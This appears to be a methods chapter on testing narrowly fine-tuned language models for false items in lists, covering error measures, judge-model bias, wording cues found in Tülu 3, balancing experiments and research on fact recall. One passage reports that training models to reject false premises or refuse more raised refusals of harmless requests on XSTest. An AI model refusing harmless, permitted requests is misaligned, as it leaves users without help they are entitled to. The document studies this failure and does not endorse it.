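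In one example, they asked a model which films won the Silwerskerm Award for best feature film between 2017 and 2022. The model listed three of the four winners and one misplaced item, *Wonderlus*, which was nominated but did not win.

The total number of false items is usually more reliable than the split between misplaced and fabricated ones. Barali and Paudel's program was right 98% of the time when it labelled an entry as true or as part of a true item, but it was less accurate at telling the types of false item apart.

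### The measures

Let $L$ be the distinct entries in a list, without repeats or placeholders, and let $V$ be the true set, with $n$ members. Three measures describe a single list:

$$\text{false-item rate}=\frac{|L\setminus V|}{|L|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|L\cap V|}{n},\qquad \text{excess}=\max(0,\ |L|-n).$$

Here $L\setminus V$ means the entries that are not in the true set. If the model names nothing, the tester can count the false-item rate as zero, provided they also report how often this happened.

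| Reply to "List all the violinists" | False-item rate | Recall | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four violinists | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| The four violinists, Greta Vandrey and Anselm Roke | 33% | 100% | 2 |
| Three violinists and Greta Vandrey | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| Marit Oldenkamp | 0% | 25% | 0 |

The false-item rate is 1 minus precision. The last reply contains no false items, so its precision is perfect even though it omits three violinists. A tester who looked only at precision would prefer a model that gives one correct name to one that gives four correct names and a wrong one. This is a danger with narrow fine-tunes, which can make answers much shorter, as Shi and colleagues found. Recall accounts for the omissions. Excess measures how far a list runs past the correct length, but it doesn't detect the error in the third reply, where the cellist takes a violinist's place.

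A fourth measure is the share of lists with at least one false item, which matters to a user who needs the whole list to be right. This measure penalizes long lists. If each item independently had a 5% chance of being false, 14% of three-item lists and 40% of ten-item lists would contain an error. Comparing wordings on the same sets reduces this problem, since the correct lists are then the same length for every wording.

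Wording sensitivity, the standard deviation of the false-item rate across paraphrases, can hide a single bad wording. If four paraphrases have false-item rates of 4%, 5%, 6% and 25%, the average is 10% and the standard deviation is about 10 points, so the tester should report all four rates. Random variation alone makes the standard deviation greater than zero, so the tester can run one wording four times and compare the standard deviation across those runs with the one across paraphrases.

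Questions with no correct items need separate results, because recall is undefined for them and the false-item rate is 100% whenever the model names anything. The useful measure for these questions is the share of replies that name at least one item.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has fine-tuned a model on questions about 60 publicly known sets that the starting model could already list, always with the same wording. The tester gives both models the training wording and a group of new paraphrases, and finds these average false-item rates:

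| Model | Training wording | New wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 5% | 19% | 14 points |

The new wording is slightly harder for the starting model too, so 3 of the fine-tuned model's 14 points may not be due to the fine-tuning. That leaves an extra change of 14 − 3 = 11 points.

To find out how precise this is, the tester calculates the extra change separately for each set. If $F$ is a false-item rate, the extra change for set $i$ is

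$$d_i=\left(F^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,\text{new}}-F^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,\text{training}}\right)-\left(F^{\text{starting}}_{i,\text{new}}-F^{\text{starting}}_{i,\text{training}}\right).$$

The average of the 60 values is 11 points. Suppose their standard deviation is 30 points, since some sets change a lot and others not at all. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is then

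$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 3.9,$$

and the 95% interval is $11\pm1.96\times3.9$, or about 3 to 19 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance variation between sets is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small or very large.

The 11 points combine two differences. With the training wording, the fine-tuned model's false-item rate is 7 points lower than the starting model's (5% against 12%). With the new wording, it is 4 points higher (19% against 15%). Most of the 11 points therefore come from an improvement that did not carry over to the new wording. Judging whether fine-tuning made results with the new wording worse requires a separate interval for the 4-point difference. For this reason, a report should give all four rates and not just the 11 points.

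The sample size is 60, the number of sets, however many answers the tester collected. Six paraphrases with five answers each would give 1,800 answers per model to the new wording, but the 30 answers about each set are related, and treating them as independent makes the result look too precise. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the answers were independent. Kaplan also used six paraphrases per question and treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of analysis. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates standard errors for grouped answers.

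Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test will detect 80% of the time. In the example, that is about 11 points. A test with 60 sets would usually miss a real effect of 5 points, so a null result is weak evidence that the wording is harmless. Halving the detectable change to about 5.5 points would take four times as many sets, or 240.

Before trusting any difference, the tester should check that the method measures roughly zero when nothing has changed. Kaplan compared two independent samples of answers from each of 40 combinations of model and settings. On one group of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Someone testing lists can run the same check by splitting the repeated answers in half and comparing the halves.

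### Facts taught only in the fine-tuning

The starting model is not a useful baseline for the Lindmoor violinists. It fails under every wording, so its score barely changes between wordings, and subtracting that change makes almost no difference. If the new wording is inherently harder, the resulting drop will be wrongly counted as an effect of fine-tuning.

The tester fine-tunes the starting model twice on the same facts. One version is trained only on "Who plays the violin?" and the same question about the other instruments. The other is trained on several wordings of each question. The tester then gives both versions paraphrases that were not used in training either one. A lower false-item rate in the second version is evidence that training on a single wording caused some of the first version's errors.

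The training data for the two fine-tunes must differ only in how varied the wording is. If the first version sees each fact five times in one wording, the second should see it once in each of five wordings, so that both get the same amount of training. The answers should also be identical. Adding "List all the violinists" with a four-name answer to only one version's data would teach that version the complete set as well as the wording. Both versions should also do about equally well on wordings from their own training, since otherwise one may have learned the facts better.

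In Kaplan's experiment, the measured drop in refusals depended on the baseline. The original Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests, and after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice it refused 62%, which suggests a drop of 25 points. But a version fine-tuned on correct advice refused only 79%, and compared with that version the drop was 16 points. The test had only 35 such requests, so the 8-point difference between the original model and the version trained on correct advice could be chance, but comparing two fine-tuned models is still safer.

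Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases from their trained generator, and their results suggest which scores to compare. They tested the model on eight paraphrases of each question from SimpleQuestions, written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy over all paraphrases rose from 21.6% to 26.3%. The share of questions answered correctly under every paraphrase with the same meaning rose much more, from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share with at least one correct answer fell from 42.0% to 36.0%, so the model became more consistent without gaining knowledge. The comparison was with the original model, not with one fine-tuned on a single wording, so some of the gain may come from extra training on this kind of question rather than from the variety of wordings.

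### Results that look like a wording effect

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Two fine-tunes that differ only in the seed can behave quite differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and its average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model's score for harmful answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Seeds don't always matter this much; Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes agreed closely.

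The interval in the worked example ignores variation between seeds. Suppose the extra change varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With one fine-tune, the standard error becomes $\sqrt{3.9^2+4.4^2}\approx5.9$, and the interval widens from 3–19 points to roughly −0.5 to 22.5, which includes zero. Averaging three fine-tunes would narrow it to about 2 to 20. A developer who wants to know whether a particular model is safe to release can test just that model, but showing that single-wording training causes false items requires several seeds.

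If the tester's answer list is incomplete, some correct answers are scored as false items. For example, if the orchestra has a fifth violinist whom the list omits, a perfect reply gets a false-item rate of 20%. Longer replies are more likely to include the missing name, so the error may not cancel out when the tester compares wordings that produce lists of different lengths. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge this risk in their test, where they checked each answer against a single Wikipedia table. The tester can correct this by looking up every apparent false item in a second source. When Barali and Paudel labelled 400 entries by hand, they found five true items that were missing from their answer lists.

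A judge model can create a wording effect in a less obvious way. Let $q_1$ be the share of false items that the judge identifies as false, and $q_0$ the share of true items that it accepts as true. If the real false-item rate is $\theta$, the judge will report on average

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the real false-item rate is 5% under both wordings and $q_1$ is 0.9. With the training wording, the model gives full names and the judge accepts 95% of true items, so the reported false-item rate is about 9%. With the new wording, the model often gives initials and the judge accepts only 85% of true items. The reported rate is then about 19%, an apparent rise of almost 10 points that comes entirely from the judge rejecting more true items.

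The tester can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample of hand-labelled entries, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, and then solve the equation for $\theta$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one pair of values fits both models in a comparison. The same caution applies to assuming that one pair fits every wording in a list test.

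Small samples make this correction very imprecise. In one comparison from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the automatic scores for two conditions differed by 11.3 points. After a correction based on 48 hand-labelled answers per condition, the difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The difference in human ratings was 7.0 points. For a test with 60 small sets, it is often simpler to have people check every entry that the program can't match exactly, so that the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

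Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Ten wordings and two measures make 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one will look significant even if wording has no effect. The tester should choose one main comparison before collecting any answers, such as the false-item rate averaged over the reserved paraphrases. For the rest, the tester can use a standard adjustment such as Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows and is included in the *evalci* library.

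## Checking whether the fine-tuning data taught a wording cue

A new wording may produce more false items because the model has learned a wording cue, a surface feature of the question that triggers a behaviour. For example, if most training questions containing "all" have long answers, the model may learn to answer any question containing "all" with a long list, however many true items there are. Experiments on broadly trained models show that a few hundred examples can teach a cue like this, and that changing the examples can weaken it. Those experiments didn't measure fabricated names in lists, so applying this explanation to the orchestra model is an inference. A tester can check it by auditing the training questions and then retraining the model on balanced examples.

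### How training data teaches a cue

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how fine-tuning data can teach a wording cue. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistake. The questions in a chunk often share a style or format unrelated to that behaviour, and the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever a question has that style or format.

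Much of the evidence comes from Tülu 3, a chat model with public training data that the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's Llama 3.1. About 250 of its training questions asked when someone invented something they had not invented, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the training answers correctly rejected the claim. But when Murray and colleagues asked Tülu 3 when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had. The model had learned to associate the denial with the form of the question as well as with false claims.

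A second group of 220 examples, out of about 940,000, taught Tülu 3 who had made it. The model then sometimes named the Allen Institute as the maker of other companies' models. The orchestra model could similarly answer a question about bassoonists with a violinist's name, because the question resembles those in its training.

Researchers already had reason to suspect such shortcuts. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a model with 770 million weights on hundreds of tasks, each with a written definition. They repeated the training with simplified definitions, which listed only the permitted labels for classification tasks and were blank for most others. The scores were almost the same. Replacing the worked example in each training prompt with a wrong one also made little difference when the model had 50 or fewer training examples per task.

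Random guessing among the permitted labels got 42.6% right on classification tasks. The model scored about 43% after training on one example per task, so most of its early improvement may have come from learning what an answer should look like. This model was small and trained in an older style. Alpaca, which was trained on more varied requests, lost 9.6 points on writing tasks when Kung and Peng removed the definitions at test time, so it did use them.

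### Searching for failures with SURF

Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find questions that trigger a behaviour where it doesn't belong. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

1. The tester writes a rubric, a description of the failure to look for, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right.
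2. A language model describes the questions in a training dataset by their attributes, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "asks for a yes or no".
3. SURF picks up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a question that has all of them. Each round produces about 360 questions.
4. The model under test answers the questions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, where a score above 70 means a clear failure.
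5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring questions found so far and uses them to choose attributes for the next round.

The weight of an attribute $a$ in the next round is

$$w(a)=\sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of kept question $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. An attribute that appears in many high-scoring questions therefore comes up more often. Scores usually levelled off after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate searches tended to find different kinds of question, so the researchers typically ran 15 at once.

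They collected 75 questions from the searches for each model and type of failure. In the search for wrong corrections, 85% of the questions for Tülu 3 produced a failure, compared with 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the searches looked for harmful wordings, these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

To use SURF on the orchestra model, a tester could take the attributes from the orchestra's training questions and write a rubric about false names. The judge would also need the true set for each question, because without it the judge couldn't detect that Anselm Roke doesn't exist.

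### Tracing a failure to training examples with TURF

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from a failed answer and searches for the training examples that may have caused it. This requires access to the training data.

1. Before any tracing, a language model writes ten attributes for each training question and ten for each training answer. TURF groups similar question attributes into 25,000 clusters.
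2. One judge model describes the failed answer in ten attributes without seeing the rubric. A second judge sees the rubric and picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. A single judge with the rubric tended to repeat it, with descriptions like "didn't follow instructions".
3. For each of the three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
4. It counts how often each question cluster occurs in the examples those attributes came from.
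5. The attribute of the failed question whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one case, Tülu 3 wrote unwanted code in reply to questions with formal vocabulary. TURF counted "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" 831 times among the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

TURF doesn't compare an attribute's count with how common the attribute is in the whole dataset, so a high count doesn't prove that the attribute caused the failure. If nearly every training question were short, "short question" would get a high count for any failure. A trace gives the tester a hypothesis, which they can confirm only by changing the training data.

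### Cues that change an answer's length or content

The case closest to fabrication involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. One mathematics dataset made up 6.8% of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data. LaTeX appeared in 23% of that dataset's questions, compared with 0.07% of those in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its answers used SymPy, a Python algebra tool. Tülu 3 can't run SymPy, so it sometimes invents the output.

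When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematical answers. A surface feature of the question made the model invent more content, though it invented tool output rather than names.

Other cues changed the length of answers. Tülu 3's training data included data-extraction tasks that paired phrases such as "You will be shown" with short answers such as "Yes" or "No". The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into the same format, without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, was hardly affected, which suggests that Tülu 3 learned the cue from its own training data.

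The language of a question can also be a cue. When asked in English how many planets are in the solar system, Tülu 3 gave the number and listed all eight. When asked in Malay, it gave only the number. These length cues all made answers shorter, so they are more direct evidence for the prediction that a narrowly fine-tuned model will omit items than for the prediction that it will add false ones.

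### What happened when researchers changed the data

To test whether the invention examples caused the false denials, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of questions about false inventions. They also added different numbers of questions about true inventions, with correct answers. Removing false-invention examples and adding true ones each reduced denials of true facts. The models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions in every case, so weakening the cue didn't remove the behaviour the developers wanted.

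The false-invention questions belonged to a larger dataset of about 11,000 examples that taught Tülu 3 to disagree with users. Leaving out the whole dataset also lowered the rate of wrong denials. A search for one exact wording can therefore miss other examples that contribute to a failure.

Even clearer evidence comes from a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often adds to the end of its answers to two-part mathematics problems. More than 100,000 training examples follow this pattern, and 93% of the training answers to such problems contain the phrase. A model trained without the phrase never used it. Models trained on mixtures of answers with and without the phrase used it more often when more of their training answers contained it.

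Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had already found the same habit by starting from the data. They searched 10,000 training examples for question features that tended to occur with answer features, and noticed the phrase. They then wrote new questions with and without five suspected triggers. Tülu 3 used the phrase mainly when a problem had several parts and mentioned a character, even in some coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model, never used it. A tester can also audit the data first, to get a prediction before looking for failures.

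Deleting examples doesn't always work. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) estimated how strongly each fine-tuning example affected abstention in four models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected 2.5% of the examples and either deleted them, doubled their weight in training or rewrote their answers. Every run used the same starting model and data order.

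The models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions when they rewrote the example answers as abstentions, and on fewer when they rewrote them as attempts to answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Removal may have worked better for Murray and colleagues because they removed a known group of nearly identical questions, whereas in a broad dataset many other examples can teach abstention. For the orchestra model, rewriting the answers in the examples is safer than deleting the examples.

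### A cue can survive rewording

A behaviour learned from one wording can persist when the wording changes. Murray and colleagues tested this by taking the 45 highest-scoring questions from each of nine searches, rewording each one 20 times and collecting 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. A learned cue could therefore still be the cause if the orchestra model pads its list after both "List all the violinists" and "Give the name of every violinist".

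Some cues depend much more on exact wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 often denied correct sums, and the researchers asked it about one of them in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It wrongly answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" It also answered no every time to the plain question "Is 2+5=7?" Replacing "Is" with "Will" reduced wrong denials to 20%, and writing the numbers as words reduced them to zero.

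The researchers found no clear grammatical or formatting rule that distinguished the wordings that failed from the rest, so testing one or two paraphrases is not enough to confirm or rule out a cue.

Text before the question also affects the answer. When the researchers put ten examples of denied inventions before a question about a true one, Tülu 3 denied the true one less often than it did with no examples. Anthropic's published system prompts also greatly reduced the failures in Claude models. A tester should therefore include the system prompt that the orchestra model's users will have. Using a larger model doesn't necessarily prevent the problem, because the versions of Tülu 3 with 70 and 405 billion weights also learned the cues that the researchers measured.

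### Can a cue change which name a model gives?

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was vague, similar to "X has an association with Y", so the pattern was a strong clue to the kind of answer wanted. The table shows how often the chat versions gave the expected answer.

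| Model | Training wording | Paraphrase | Same pattern, opposite meaning | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 93% | 53% | 90% | 42% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 92% | 75% | 90% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 84% | 93% | 40% |

The models gave the trained answer about as often when the sentence denied the association as when it stated it, so they were relying heavily on the pattern. The paraphrase column is the most relevant to the orchestra model. After training on one sentence pattern for each type of fact, the models gave the expected name 10 to 40 percentage points less often when the same statement was structured differently. This drop was smaller in larger models.

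The last column probably overstates the number of errors. When given a sentence pattern from another type of fact, one model associated the United Kingdom with England instead of the expected answer, London. England is a reasonable answer because the sentence called only for an association. Other replies were less reasonable, such as "the Ottawa River" where the answer should have been Toronto. Shaib and colleagues describe their evidence on hallucination as preliminary.

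The experiment shows that wording can change which name a narrowly fine-tuned model gives. But each statement had only one expected answer, so the models never had to end a list. The wrong names in the published sample were also mostly real.

Narrow fine-tuning can also increase fabrication. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), models fine-tuned on financial text fabricated figures at rates of 58.8% to 100%, compared with 0% to 9.4% for the starting model. The difference appeared with both short tables and longer passages. However, the models fabricated numbers, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of question wording, so it is still an inference that a wording cue could lead the orchestra model to invent Anselm Roke.

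### Auditing the orchestra's training questions

With a few hundred examples, a tester can read every question and doesn't need TURF. The audit records three things about each example: the quantifier in the question, the number of names in the answer, and whether the answer ever says that there is nobody to name. Suppose the orchestra's fine-tuning data has 400 examples:

| Question | Examples | Names in the answer | Answers that decline |
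|---|---|---|---|
| "Who plays the …?" | 180 | One, or two in six cases | 0 |
| "Name a …" | 140 | One | 0 |
| Any question with "all", "every" or "some" | 0 | None to count | 0 |
| Questions about concerts and venues | 80 | None | 0 |

The fine-tuning data can't have taught the model that "all" means a long list, because the word never appears in it. If the fine-tuning controls the length of the answer, "List all the violinists" should produce one or two names. The six-name reply contradicts that, so its extra names probably come from somewhere else, such as the model's general training or gaps in what it knows about the players.

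Second, the model should name someone when asked to list the bassoonists, because none of its training answers decline. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this prediction. In its experiments, wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the training answers to questions that were also unfamiliar to the starting model. The Lindmoor orchestra was entirely unfamiliar to the starting model, and every training answer about its players gave a name.

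In a larger dataset, the tester can measure how strongly a cue $c$, such as the word "all", goes with a behaviour $b$, such as an answer of six or more names:

$$P(b\mid c)-P(b\mid \text{not } c).$$

If 90% of answers to questions containing "all" are long, and 85% of answers to other questions are too, the difference is only 5 percentage points, so "all" is a weak cue. Counting only the long answers to "all" questions would make the cue look much stronger.

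### The balancing experiment

Suppose the developer adds 80 list examples to the data. They cover 40 groups of players, 20 large ones with six or more members and 20 small ones with one to three. Every large group appears twice after "List all", and every small group appears twice after "Who are". This makes the cue as strong as possible, since every "List all" question has a long answer and no other question does. We predict that the model will write too many names after "List all the violinists", because there are only four violinists, fewer than in any "List all" answer in its training.

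To test this, the tester fine-tunes the starting model on three versions of the data. All three have the same groups and the same answers, and differ only in which wording goes with which group:

| Version | "List all", large groups | "List all", small groups | "Who are", large groups | "Who are", small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Balanced | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
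| Reversed | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

All three versions should also use the same number of training passes and the same order of groups, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, and each version needs several random seeds. None of the 80 examples should list the violinists, because the violinists are part of the test. The 400 earlier examples stay in every version, so all three models have the same chance to learn who the violinists are.

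The tester then asks each model for the violinists and other groups of four or five members, using both wordings. The pattern of extra names points to the cause:

| Where the extra names appear | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| After "List all" in the original model, after "Who are" in the reversed model, and about equally after both in the balanced model | A wording cue from the fine-tuning data |
| After "List all" in all three models | The wording itself, or a habit from earlier training |
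| After both wordings in all three models | Missing knowledge, or a general problem with stopping |

The tester should also choose questions where the cue and the correct answer disagree. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses this method on a model that rates the sentiment of reviews. Reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance were more positive in the training data but more negative in the test data, so a model that relied on this cue scored lower. For the original orchestra model, "List all the flautists" is such a question, because the cue favors a long list but there are only two flautists. The model has already seen both names as a complete list after "Who are the flautists?", so a third name would be hard to explain by missing information.

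The starting model should answer the same requests, with the list of players included in the prompt. If it is already a chat model, its earlier training may have taught it to respond to wording cues. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), small surface changes made the answers of seven instruction-tuned models much less complete, whereas the base versions of such models showed only noisy effects.

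One orchestra won't provide enough test groups, since even 60 sets are only enough to detect large effects reliably. The tester can invent several more orchestras with different players and add them to all three versions of the data.

Each question about an empty group needs a matching question about a group that exists. If the developer adds "List all the bassoonists" with the answer "There are none", and every other question of that form also has an empty answer, the model may start to deny that the orchestra has a harpist. Tülu 3 made this mistake with the lightning rod. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) built a balanced dataset of this kind in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, with 2,365 questions that contain a false premise and corrected versions whose premise is true. About 256 training examples were enough for the models they tested to tell the two kinds apart.

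The tester then has to measure wrong denials as well as false names. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) compared several methods for making models reject false premises, and found that better rejection consistently came with worse answers to ordinary questions. Luo and colleagues found a similar result when they rewrote training answers to strengthen safety refusals. One model's score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, where a higher score means fewer refusals of harmless requests. If the balanced orchestra model no longer names a bassoonist but wrongly says there is no harpist, the new examples have taught it a different cue in place of the original one.

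## Checking whether the model knows the items

If false names appear after both wordings in all three versions of the balancing experiment, a learned wording cue probably isn't the cause. The model may never have learned the true names, or it may have stored them in a form that the new wording doesn't retrieve. In either case, it will probably guess. A tester can tell these two causes apart by asking about each item separately in several ways. Here, a model "knows" a fact if at least one wording gets the right answer more often than guessing would.

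Most of the evidence comes from questions with a single answer. The one experiment that tracked lists entry by entry used models from 2024 and earlier, none narrowly fine-tuned, so applying these results to the orchestra model is an inference.

### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail completely in the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. The name always came first in one group of 30 facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first in another group. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.

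| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 97% partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the question reversed the order, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. Enlarging the dataset didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders. But models could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they retain from training.

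In a list request, the user gives a property and asks for names. The orchestra's training questions ("Who plays the harp?") also go from property to name, so the reversal curse shouldn't stop the model from listing the violinists. It could stop a model trained only on player profiles, such as "Marit Oldenkamp plays the violin". That model might give the right instrument for every player and still fill a list of violinists with guesses.

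Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%, even with ten attempts. This result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

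The training method also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results on reversal tasks when models also train on text in reverse order, with the names left intact. These experiments are two or more years old and don't show how strong the effect is in current models, so a tester needs to measure it.

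### Facts that depend on the surrounding text

A model can also reproduce a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies of all these people, then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of them and tested the models on questions about the other half.

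| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and shuffled orders | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the models predicted the start of each fact in the text with over 99% accuracy but gave few correct answers to questions. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Making the models larger or training them for longer didn't help.

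To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal activity. When the model had been trained on single biographies, the classifier barely beat chance at identifying a person's employer from the name. It succeeded only when it read the activity just before the employer appeared in the text, because the model had tied the employer to the preceding facts rather than to the person. When the model had been trained on the varied biographies, the classifier could identify nearly every fact from the name alone.

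This is strong evidence that varied restatements make facts easier to recall, at least in small models trained from scratch. But when Berglund and colleagues used 30 paraphrases of each fact, they didn't help with reversed questions, because all 30 kept the same order.

In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in newer models that had already completed their general training. Knowledge editing means changing particular facts in such a model. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages that each contained several facts, then asked about each fact separately. Scores were much lower for facts that came later in the passage, by up to 56% on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

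They then put the original preceding text back in front of each question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer almost recovered. The model had therefore stored the fact but needed that text to retrieve it.

Zhou and colleagues also give a proof for a simplified model trained for a single step. The proof assumes that the model attends almost entirely to two tokens, one relevant to the fact and one that happens to be nearby. Training ties the new answer to the combination of the two. If the nearby token is missing later, the model uses an older association of the relevant token instead. The orchestra model could similarly tie "Piers Lansby" to the combination of "Name a" and "violinist", and give a more familiar name when only "violinist" is present. This is an inference, since the experiments removed the preceding text and didn't reword the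 question.

Paraphrasing the passages made recall worse in this experiment and didn't help with the later facts. This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, but they trained new models instead of editing existing ones, and they got their best results by shuffling the facts as well as rewording them. Paraphrases alone may not make a fact accessible from every wording.

### How new facts damage old ones

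Fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can also make it less accurate about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and questions about real people, places and works. They first sorted the questions by how well the model could already answer them. To do this, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set collected one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5.

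| Category | Answers at temperature zero | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on separate test questions peaked at 43.0% after a few passes through the data and fell to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all the facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Even on test questions in the highly known category, it dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

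A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. If half the dataset is unknown and the model learns all of it, the unknown half therefore subtracts about four points. The harm also extended to question types that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

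The orchestra model is close to the worst case, because every fact about the players is new and the developer has to keep training until the model learns them. Stopping early would protect the model's older knowledge, but the model would not learn who the violinists are. However, the experiment used only one model, and it measured damage to the model's knowledge of other facts rather than errors about the newly taught ones.

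Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, followed up with invented people, which let them control exactly what each model knew. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about the birth year, death year, university and field of study of half of these people and tested it on the other half. When they replaced all the fine-tuning questions of one type with questions about new people, accuracy on that type fell by more than half. Even a few new facts greatly reduced accuracy if the fine-tuning data contained no known facts of the same type.

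They also tested whether the damage spreads through similar wording or similar meaning. They fine-tuned the model on a reasoning task about new people, then had it answer variants of that task about people it already knew.

| Test question compared with the training task | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording and meaning | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
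| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
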